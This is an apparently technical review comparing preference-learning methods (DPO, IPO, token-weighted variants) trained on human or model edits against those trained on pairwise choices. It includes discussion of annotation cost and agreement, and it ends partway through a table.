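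(The published formula omits the division by $\beta$. With the division restored, DPO recovers the ideal model only if its own coefficient is 1. A coefficient of 0.1 would make the differences between log-ratios ten times too large.)

The weak point of the assumption is that it requires users in the example to change the right answer to the wrong one 30% of the time. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives nonzero probability to every text the reference model can write, so the balance equation rules out edits that only go one way. A competent user who always corrects "iron" and never introduces it violates the equation. The edited text would then win every time, which would require an infinite difference in reward.

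Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best possible response in a single edit. Together, the two assumptions imply that one round of editing reduces the distance between the model's distribution of texts and the ideal one to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous value. Repeatedly fine-tuning on new edits and redeploying the model would therefore bring it close to the ideal, given enough edits in each round.

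### What the bounds depend on

Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound for each reading. The table shows, up to constant factors, how many edits are enough to bring a model's cost within $\epsilon$ of the ideal model's. This cost includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Method | Edits needed | Error that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $\dfrac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$ | At most about $(1-\gamma)\,D$ |
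| DPO | $\dfrac{C \log(N/\delta)}{\beta^2\, \sigma'(-V)^2\, \epsilon^2}$ | None |
| Cost-based reinforcement learning | $\dfrac{\log(N/\delta) + K d \log(M/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$ | None |

$N$ is the number of candidate models, $M$ the number of candidate cost models, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure.

For supervised fine-tuning, $D$ is the average distance between the reference model and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $D$ is 0.5, the remaining error is proportional to 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and to 0.45 when $\gamma$ is 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore works well if users usually correct the drafts fully or if the drafts were already nearly ideal.

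The DPO bound doesn't contain $\gamma$, so half-finished edits don't worsen it as long as the balance equation holds. The bound depends on coverage, $C$, which is large if a candidate model can make much bigger errors on its own responses than on those in the log. It also depends on $V$, which limits the difference in implicit reward within a pair. $V$ affects the bound through $\sigma'$, the slope of the sigmoid, which shrinks quickly as $V$ grows. Raising $V$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of edits needed by about 870.

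Cost-based learning doesn't need the balance equation. In its bound, $K$ is the average of $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the reference model's drafts, which is large if the ideal model often generates texts that the reference model rarely generates. The bound also depends on $d$, the complexity of the cost models, so the method suits costs that follow a simple rule. However, the algorithm in the proof scores each draft by the highest cost that any plausible cost model predicts. This score is impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues didn't run the algorithm.

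### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the other two readings with Qwen3-32B in place of the user. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote summaries and emails based on articles from four sources, and Qwen3-32B edited them to fit hidden preferences that varied with the source, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A strong simulated user applied every preference on the list, and a weak one applied a random selection.

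Each model trained on 20,000 edits for summaries or 10,000 for emails, all from one kind of user. At test time, a strong user edited every model's drafts on 200 new tasks. The table gives the average edit distance divided by draft length, over three runs. Lower is better, and the figure can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
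|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and supervised loss combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Automatic choice among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised fine-tuning on summaries performed much worse when the training edits came from weak users, as the theory predicts. On emails the difference was only 0.03. This is close to the noise level, since the untrained model's two email scores differ by 0.02 even though they measure the same thing.

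DPO did equally well with strong and weak users' edits on emails, also as predicted. On summaries, though, it did worse with strong users' edits than with weak users' edits or no training, which the bound does not explain.

One likely cause is that DPO and the combined loss both tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. For every method, Misra and colleagues cut off responses once they started repeating 200 consecutive characters. The DPO scores were therefore measured after this correction, and they fit the failures on similar pairs described earlier. The way training settings were chosen may also have hurt DPO, because Misra and colleagues picked the settings that gave held-out user edits the highest probability, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

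The combined loss was by far the best on summaries, so the rejected draft provides useful information that the finished text alone does not. But on weak users' emails, it was no better than leaving the model untrained. The last row of the table comes from a program that tries the trained models during the test and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the fewest edits. The program never came first, but its worst-case shortfall was the smallest, just below that of the combined loss. The pattern was similar when Llama-3.3-70B played the user at test time.

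No real users took part in these experiments. Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work.

### Translators' corrections as preferences

Professional translators routinely correct machine output, a practice called post-editing. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024) proposes using these corrections in place of pairwise judgements. An annotator choosing between two plausible translations may have to decide whether fluency, faithfulness or terminology matters more. A post-editor instead decides that the draft needs changing and writes a better version.

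Berger and colleagues cite *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) as evidence that pairwise judgements are unreliable. In that study, 14 students compared pairs of translated sentences and 16 rated the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale. The table shows their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

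| Judgements included | Pairwise choices | Five-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All, unadjusted | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| All, ratings standardised for each rater | – | 0.28 |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Only the translations that divided raters least | 0.35 | 0.32 |

(The ratings in the last two rows are standardised too.)

The evidence that ratings are more reliable than pairwise choices is weaker than the citation suggests. Raw agreement between raters was equally poor for both, and ratings were clearly ahead only after Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for harsh and lenient raters and dropped the inconsistent ones. When they filtered out translations instead of raters, pairwise choices did slightly better. Ratings were more useful for training, though, improving translation quality by 1.1 BLEU points compared with 0.8 for choices. Raters had the most trouble comparing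 two translations that were similar and both flawed, so an outsider might struggle to judge an edited pair that the editor found easy.

Berger and colleagues used 7,000 post-edited translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian to train Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, in up to two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected translations comes first and makes the model more likely to produce such texts. Preference training then teaches it to prefer them to the machine drafts.

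For the preference stage they avoided DPO, because in an edited pair the same text wins every time and DPO would keep widening the gap. They chose IPO (identity preference optimization), which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target gap is 5, and the loss rises again if the gap exceeds 5. This suits one-way edits, which violate the balance equation.

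The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural model that rates translations, here without access to a reference translation.

| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the dataset | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Translators' corrections | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Tower-Base, before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO alone | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| IPO and supervised loss combined | 97.5 | 93.7 |
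| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the combined loss | 97.6 | 94.8 |

The order of training matters most in Russian. Before training, Tower-Base often translated its instructions instead of the source sentence. IPO alone could not fix this, because it only widens the gap between the probabilities of two texts and may leave both unlikely. When preference training followed supervised fine-tuning, the model's translations surpassed the translators' own corrections in both languages.

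Nobody checked these gains with human judges. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which favours models that score well on the larger version. The two-stage methods also beat supervised fine-tuning on a separate metric, MetricX, so the improvement probably isn't just an artefact of XCOMET, though scores based on word overlap with a reference translation fell.

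One reason to keep the machine drafts is that supervised fine-tuning made them more likely as well as the corrections, even though the model never saw the drafts in training. This is presumably because the drafts and corrections share so much text. On the Russian test set, the drafts gained more than the corrections did. The model gave the higher average log-probability to the correction in 59% of edited pairs before training, 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after the full two-stage method.

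### When an edit does not reveal a preference

Early stopping is the easiest problem to accommodate. Tucker and colleagues measure it with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

$$R(y') - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big) - \xi$$

Here $R$ is the user's private reward, $y^*$ is the best possible response, and $\xi$ allows for noise. If the draft is worth 4 and the best response is worth 10, an edit with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no noise must be worth at least 7. The bound on the model's average shortfall is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so edits that close half as much of the gap to the best response double the bound but don't prevent learning. In simulations, rewriting only the last five tokens of each summary was enough for the model to improve.

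Wrong edits may do more harm than the reported results suggest. In a test on film reviews, the method kept learning even when the worse text was marked as preferred in about 40% of the pairs. But the simulated user created those pairs by picking the best available text that was still worse than the draft, so the two texts were probably close in quality in many of them. A real user may make a larger error, such as replacing a correct figure with a false one.

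Faults that users never notice are even harder to handle. The weak user in the experiments by Misra and colleagues picks preferences at random, so each preference comes up many times over thousands of edits. But a real user who can't tell that a statistic is wrong will leave it in every time. Imitation trains the model to repeat the error, DPO largely ignores it because both texts contain it, and the cost reading treats it as correct.

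*Disclose with Care* (2026) gives some idea of how much people miss when editing, although its participants edited their own replies to an interview chatbot rather than a model's drafts. When software suggested changes to protect their privacy, 95% of manual edits removed personal information. Without suggestions, most edits left the amount of personal information unchanged, and some increased it.

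Another weakness of scoring drafts by edit distance is that a bad draft scores well if the user stops editing early. A hurried user who fixes only one of ten faulty words produces an edit distance of one. Edit distance also doesn't measure the importance of a change, so rephrasing a greeting can count as a larger edit than correcting a dose.

Some edits reflect facts the model could not have known. A user may delete a true paragraph because the recipient has already read it, or add a meeting time that is not in the context. The user does prefer the new version, but training on it may teach the model to omit useful material or invent meeting times.

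Research on chat logs gives mixed evidence on the value of user feedback. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines users' follow-up messages in two large collections of conversations and finds them informative about users but noisy for training. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) finds that models make more substantive revisions with the user's comments than without them. An edit is more specific than a comment but usually doesn't include a reason.

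### Using only the edited tokens

The methods of Misra, Tucker and their colleagues all use whole responses, as does the 2024 translation study. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a difficulty for IPO. If two translations share a long opening, the few remaining tokens must produce the entire target gap, so a one-word correction requires a much larger change per token than a full rewrite. They suggest exploring different targets for different pairs but haven't tested this.

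An earlier method from the same group does label tokens. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, have the model translate each training sentence anew before every pass through the data. A program compares this translation $\hat y$ with the translator's corrected text $y'$ and finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order. The loss is

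$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t m_t \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0.5 for a token in the shared sequence and −0.5 for any other. The loss therefore distinguishes the tokens that differ but is not restricted to them. It trains on every token of the correction and also rewards the shared tokens, which FIGA leaves alone.

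Adding the labels cut the edits needed per 100 words from 31.3 to 30.7. When the model had first learned to imitate the system that wrote the original drafts, adding them cut the edits from 30.8 to 30.4. Both gains are statistically significant but small, and it is surprising that the second is smaller. If labels help because they mark a system's own errors, they should help most when the model resembles the system that the translators corrected.

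The labels also only approximate the translators' edits, because they mark where the model's latest translation differs from a correction of another system's draft. Some of them therefore penalise acceptable alternatives. Using the original drafts would avoid this, but in preliminary trials labels from a fixed set of translations improved the model at first and then made it worse, probably because a model stops making its old mistakes as it learns and fixed labels keep penalising them.

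Training only on the tokens that real users edit would require new edits of the current model's drafts, with both the draft and the edited version saved. Translation companies usually publish the correction and discard the draft. Unedited tokens would have to count as neutral, since a user may have overlooked a fault in them. Someone would also have to filter out additions that depend on information only the user has. These additions are a few tokens among hundreds in a whole-response loss, but they would get most of the weight in a loss on edited tokens alone.

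## The case for choosing between independent responses

Training on edited tokens requires an editor, a saved draft and a program to match the draft to its edited version, while training on choices between two independent responses requires none of these. Researchers who rely on such choices argue that training can find the decisive tokens without edits to mark them, and that comparing whole responses captures preferences that no correction of a draft can express.

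### The token rewards that DPO learns unaided

The token rewards that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO come from the following derivation. Suppose each token may earn a reward $r_t$. Let $V_t$ be the value of the text before token $t$, meaning the total reward the ideal model $\pi^*$ can still expect from there, less the penalty for departing from the reference model. The ideal model then satisfies

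$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

A token's log-ratio therefore reflects both the token's own reward and the change in value it causes. Suppose annotators reward only the finished answer about the Earth's crust, and the value is 2 before the third element and −1 after the model writes "iron". "Iron" receives no reward itself, so its term is −1 − 2 = −3. A token that leaves the value unchanged has a term of zero.

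Summing the terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value then cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as $Z(x)$ does in the original derivation, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

The derivation assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards. It also describes the ideal model, which DPO reaches only with enough comparisons to rank every response.

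The direct evidence is qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The token rewards identified both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. The model had learned to do this from ordinary comparisons, although it took a hand-made edit to show it. Less directly, searching for summaries with a high total log-probability raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, as one would expect if log-probabilities act as rewards. Wider searches produced longer summaries and lower win rates.

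With limited data, training can credit the wrong tokens. If "calcium" and a correct percentage always appear together in chosen responses, the labels provide no way to separate their effects. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, demonstrate a related weakness. They trained models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Rewards computed from log-ratios ranked the original responses perfectly but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. An ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

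The 2% score is far worse than guessing because tokens compete for probability. Raising the probability of "Sure" lowers that of other words that fit the same place, including "Absolutely", which means much the same. DPO can therefore learn wording instead of meaning, though eight training responses are an extreme case. On unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics or code, the log-ratio rewards did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

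The token rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* derives token weights from these rewards and finds that only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training are also in the top fifth at the end.

Those who favour edits can also cite a visual example. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the token rewards from DPO and DPO-BMC, a variant that trains on edited pairs, on one response pair. DPO's rewards are nearly uniform, although it penalises a few wrong tokens, while DPO-BMC gives high rewards to critical words such as "descending order". The theorem is sound, but both sides rely largely on hand-picked examples when they argue about how well DPO assigns credit in practice.

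### Estimating token weights from two contrasting models

If DPO spreads credit too thinly across tokens, a second round of training can sharpen it without edited responses. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *TIS-DPO* that DPO would be most stable if every token in a response had the same expected reward. In real data, expected rewards differ between tokens, so their method weights the tokens to compensate.

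They start with two versions of a model, $\pi^+$, which leans towards good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans towards bad ones. There are three ways to get them:

- prompt one model to be harmless and then to be harmful;
- fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones;
- train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels.

Both versions then read each training response, and the difference between their log-probabilities for a token estimates its reward. A clipped exponential turns the estimate into a token weight:

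$$w_t = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one. Suppose a chosen response calls a request "unethical", and $\pi^+$ gives that word a probability of 0.3 while $\pi^-$ gives it 0.1, so its weight is 3. If a word in the rejected response has a probability of 0.05 under $\pi^+$ and 0.2 under $\pi^-$, clipping cuts its weight from 4 to 1.65. Weights are capped at 1.65 for rejected tokens and 4.48 for chosen ones, so the method puts more emphasis on raising the probability of good tokens, as FIGA does. The weights multiply the log-ratios in the DPO loss. A further term corrects for the weighted distance from the reference model, but makes little difference.

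The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that the safety classifier Llama-Guard classified as safe. PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH are the two training datasets.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| Weights from prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
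| Weights from fine-tuned copies | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| Weights from DPO-trained copies | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Gains of 17 to 36 points are much larger than anything edit weights have achieved over plain DPO, although helpfulness scores barely moved in most cases. However, two different models have identical scores on Anthropic-HH in both of the lower rows, which suggests a copying error. In an ablation that replaced the weights with random numbers, safety fell to 21%. But Liu and colleagues say these numbers lay between the clipping limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If so, a quarter of them were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction, so the result doesn't show that the placement of positive weights matters. A fairer control set every weight to 1 and gave 74.9%, about the same as plain DPO.

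An advocate of edits would reply that $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are trained on the same labels as DPO. If chosen responses tend to be longer as well as safer, the token weights will reflect both differences. An edit adds new information because someone has read the text and marked the fault. This reply is an argument rather than a finding, since Liu and colleagues did not test weights from edits. In the TD-DPO study, however, weights from edits did beat weights from the model's confidence.

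*Se-DPO* updates its token weights throughout training, giving more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards and accounting for the reference model's uncertainty. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the untrained model's 7.9. With weights held fixed during training, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was only 41.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of TIS-DPO, whose weights are also fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) runs the model on its response again, with and without the information used to check it, and gives more credit to tokens whose predictions change.

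### When the better response needs a different plan

Token weights, however estimated, help most when a few tokens determine a response's quality. Suppose a user asks how many games a knockout tournament with 1,000 players needs, and whether there is a quick way to see it. The model's draft counts the games in each round (500, 250, 125, 63 and so on) and gets a total of 1,000. The fourth round should have 62 games, because 125 players remain and one sits out. An editor changes 63 to 62 and the total to 999, which makes every statement in the draft true.

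A draft may correctly calculate the number of games in a 1,000-player knockout tournament, while a better answer explains that each game eliminates one player and 999 must be eliminated, so there are 999 games. The two answers share almost no words, and a text halfway between them would be worse than either. Aligning them to produce token labels would mark nearly every word of the draft's correct calculation as bad. An annotator who sees both answers can simply pick the second. DPO then favours its opening words over the draft's, and those words set the approach for the rest of the answer.

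The same difficulty arises when the choice is whether to answer at all. In one of Liu and colleagues' training pairs, the user wants to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The rejected response recommends pseudonyms and encryption, and the chosen one refuses. Correcting the advice would only make it more useful to the user.

Tone and length also depend on the whole text, so a sentence that is clear by itself can still make a response too long. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score each sentence of independently written responses on five qualities. They treat helpfulness, correctness and safety as properties of single sentences, but observe that completeness tends to rise as a response covers more, while clarity tends to fall as it gets longer and more repetitive.

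Training on these sentence scores improved only slightly on plain DPO for models that were already extensively tuned. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored 30.3%, compared with 29.4% under plain DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 27.0%, compared with 25.9%, with margins of error of about two points. A less thoroughly tuned Llama gained more, rising from 3.7% to 6.9%. Finer labels may matter less once a model is generally competent, but Li and colleagues did not set out to test that.

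In the tournament example, an editor can get a new plan with a tiny edit by replacing the draft's first words with "Each game", discarding the rest and letting the model continue. Yakovleva and colleagues already train on corrections of this kind, though mostly for instructions about form. The limit therefore applies to edits that keep the rest of the draft. An editor can also rewrite freely, as GPT-4-turbo did for CLAIR, but then the changed tokens no longer show what was wrong. None of these studies compares edits with whole-response choices on prompts that call for a different plan, so this part of the case rests on reasoning.

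### Alternatives that the draft never contains

A model can only learn to prefer an approach that appears somewhere in its data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove an idealised version of this, in which DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in a comparison. In real networks, which share parameters between responses, probability can move to texts outside the data, as happens in likelihood displacement, but nothing directs it towards the good ones.

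Two separately generated responses can at least take different approaches, but experiments suggest that with ordinary sampling they often don't. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if every sampled reply is secular, no annotator can express the first preference. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a dataset can have diverse participants and still limit the opinions they can express.

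Zhang and colleagues tried to train Llama models towards each of four broad values, such as traditional or secular ones. A GPT-4o judge chose the response closest to the target value, and the same judge later compared the trained model with the original. When the candidates were separate samples, the trained models won about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. Drawing the samples from 21 different models did not help. When the researchers used a single prompt to get four responses representing diverse values from one model, win rates rose to about 70–90%.

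This is the best experimental support for choosing between whole responses, but it counts against generating them independently, because the successful candidates were written together so that they would differ. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps separate sampling but draws many responses, then pairs the most unusual of the good ones with the most typical of the bad. A human editor can also add what the model never samples with a short insertion, such as a sentence affirming someone's faith. Zhang and colleagues did not include edited pairs.

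However, diversity between candidates is not valuable in itself. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained three small models with DPO on pairs from various sources. Gains on AlpacaEval tended to be larger when the edit distance within pairs was smaller (a correlation of −0.51) and when the gap in reward-model score was larger (0.43). A combined measure, which divides the reward gap by the distance between the texts, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gains.

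That is only weak support for edits, because selecting pairs for similarity alone helped much less than selecting them for a large reward gap. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, choosing the pair with the largest reward gap from the model's own samples raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%. Choosing the most similar pair, whatever the gap, raised it to only 14.8%. Advocates of edits can fairly object that two similar samples are usually about equally good, whereas a correction improves quality a lot while changing little text. The average edit distances in the main datasets were also between 370 and 542 tokens, so the correlation may not hold for one-word corrections.

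The quality of the chosen response may matter more than either distance or contrast. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses, at a similar reward gap, added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap with the same chosen response added about 1 point. This result supports drawing many samples and keeping the best, but it equally supports having a stronger writer revise the model's answer. Quality also can't be the whole explanation, because DPO made D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' model worse when they used fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo as the chosen responses.

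## Annotation cost and label noise compared

Researchers also disagree about how edits and choices differ in cost and reliability. Critics of edits usually object that writing a better response takes much longer than picking one. Advocates reply that annotators must already read both responses closely to choose between them, so pointing out the faults adds little work. They also expect edits to produce cleaner labels because an edit shows where the fault is, but two people reading the same response seldom find the same faults.

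### Marking faults and leaving the writing to a model

CH-Wang and colleagues asked people only to mark the faults and had a model do the rewriting. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, such as how to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked their reasons on a prepared list, and then chose the better answer.

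Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. Llama then received its answer with the highlights and reasons, and rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, so an answer with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. If a check based on Levenshtein distance found that a step had changed more than one place, Llama generated the chain again. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 steps.

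The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for a choice alone. The extra 36 seconds covered about ten highlights with nearly four reasons each, or 3.5 seconds per highlight, which is too little time if all the marking was additional work. Most of it must have replaced thinking that annotators do anyway before they choose, as CH-Wang and colleagues explain, unless the two timings came from people or questions that were not comparable. Randomly assigning annotators either to choose only or to mark and choose would test this explanation.

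One session yields a choice and, on average, 9.4 rewriting steps, so CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per preference pair. They also warn against simply counting pairs. Pairs from the same session are not independent judgements, because they share a question and a reader, and a reader who misunderstood the question may have got all of them wrong.

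### What the marked passages were worth

The table gives Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons of the trained models' answers. A lead of 169 points, for example, corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons.

| Training | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
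| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| A selection of the steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All the steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 22-point difference between the final rewrites and the stepwise edits is not statistically significant. Using nearly five times as many steps added only 14 points, so the extra pairs from a session seem to contain little new information.

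The model trained on choices did worse than the stepwise model, but the human judges made only 263 comparisons, on 40 questions, and the 95% interval for the deficit runs from 4 to 247 points. GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons, which put the deficit between 207 and 291 points. The stepwise model's lead is therefore probably real, but its size as judged by humans is uncertain.

Besides using different pairs, the models trained on edits started from a copy of Llama already fine-tuned on the final rewrites, while the choice-trained model started from Llama itself. Fine-tuning alone brought no gain (1377 against 1383), so it is unlikely to explain the whole lead, but it may have made the later preference training work better. It is also unclear how much annotation each model used. CH-Wang and colleagues count 277 annotated answers and 277 choices, but 277 answers make only about 139 pairs.

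They also used a validation set to pick the loss for each kind of data. DPO worked best for choices, and APO-down worked best for every kind of edited pair. Plain DPO on the stepwise pairs could make training break down completely. They give no figures for this, but it fits the failures that other researchers found on nearly identical pairs. The rating of 1634 therefore depends on using APO-down rather than plain DPO.

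### What it costs to write an edit

These annotators highlighted text and did not rewrite it, so the 9% overhead is for marking faults. Editing by hand takes much longer. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, mostly translation students, worked on machine translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its wrong words. Training on about 1,000 sentences of either kind raised translation quality equally, from 23.9 to 24.6 BLEU. Training on only a fifth of the corrections, which take about as much effort as marking all the sentences, gave a score of 24.1.

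Choices are not always quick, though. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three ways of annotating image descriptions. In the first two, annotators either rewrote the model's response by hand until it was acceptable or ranked four responses. In the third, they found the first wrong token and replaced it, usually by clicking on one of the model's own alternatives. The model then continued from the correction, as in the method of Yakovleva and colleagues, and annotators repeated this until the response was acceptable.

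| Method | Median time | Mean time | Preference pairs per prompt | Prompts with an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand | 681 s | 711 s | 0.95 | 21 of 21 |
| Ranking four responses | 336 s | 684 s | 6 | 11 of 21 |
| Correcting a token and continuing | 330 s | 516 s | 7.43 | 21 of 21 |

Ranking has half the median time of rewriting, but its mean time is only 4% lower, because on hard prompts the annotator must compare four long, flawed responses. The mean is the better guide to cost because a project pays for total time. Choosing between two responses takes less reading than ranking four, so it would look cheaper.

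On average, correcting and continuing was about a quarter faster than either alternative. One reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that a mistake often recurs through a response. An editor has to find every occurrence, but if the annotator corrects the first one and lets the model continue, the model usually stays consistent with the correction. The trial had only three annotators and 21 prompts, it tested the developers' own tool, and nobody trained a model on the results.

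These timings leave out quality control, which can take more work than the editing. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people wrote feedback on each response, and the researchers kept the feedback from the three who agreed most. Another person then edited the response to follow it and summarized the changes. The researchers excluded responses that most people found perfect, which need no edit, or useless, which need a complete rewrite. A language model compared each summary with the feedback and removed any comments the editor appeared to have ignored. This process produced 14,461 edited responses. Wang and colleagues give no time or price per edit, but each one took at least four people.

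Many edits still had to be redone because the editors changed what they themselves disliked instead of what the feedback asked for. The data include both a failed and a reworked edit for 3,274 general and scientific responses, while the finished collection has 6,044 edited responses of those two kinds. When the researchers looked into such disagreements, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues blame the incentives, since an editor who admits a serious fault then has to fix it. The failed edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the reworked edits lengthened them by 33, probably because deleting is less work than writing.

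A model can replace the human editors, but it may copy responses instead of editing them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the human edits, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. They suspect it learned to copy because human editors keep most of the original tokens, and copying predicts those correctly. If so, shared tokens again outweighed edited ones in the loss. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good edits over copies stopped the behavior.

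General-purpose models can edit responses cheaply. FIGA's revisions cost about a tenth of a cent each, but ChatGPT had reference answers when it made them. Without reference answers, even strong models have trouble finding the error. Yang and colleagues gave several models responses that annotators had either accepted or corrected. GPT-6 located the annotator's first correction in 24% of the faulty responses and left only 17% of the acceptable ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 left 53% unchanged but located just 15% of the corrections. The location scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because annotators also often disagree about which token is the first wrong one. Unnecessary changes to acceptable text are a more serious problem, because they would become false token labels.

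To settle the question of cost, researchers would have to spend the same number of paid hours, including all checking and rework, on choices, marks and hand-written edits, then compare the models trained on each. Kreutzer and colleagues plotted quality against annotation time for marks and corrections, but not for choices. Marks gave higher quality after about five and a half hours.

### Why annotators mark different passages

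All four of CH-Wang's annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer wins about half the time, two annotators agree on roughly 74% of pairs. Their agreement on the exact passages was negligible.

CH-Wang and colleagues interpret the variation in annotators' marks as the range of preferences a model should satisfy, not as noise. They had not asked anyone to mark every fault, so annotators may have left out many marks they would have accepted as reasonable if asked.

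Their own figures support this only in part. The highlights average about 80 words, and two people who object to the same claim could easily start and stop at different words, so exact matching is too strict a test. But the highlights add up to about 415 words per answer. If a typical answer had 600 words, an annotator would have highlighted about two-thirds of it (less if highlights overlapped), so it seems unlikely that annotators left out most of what they disliked.

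*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations and later reviewed existing marks without knowing whether these were their own or a colleague's. The results cover two language pairs.

| What the reviewer did | Own earlier marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
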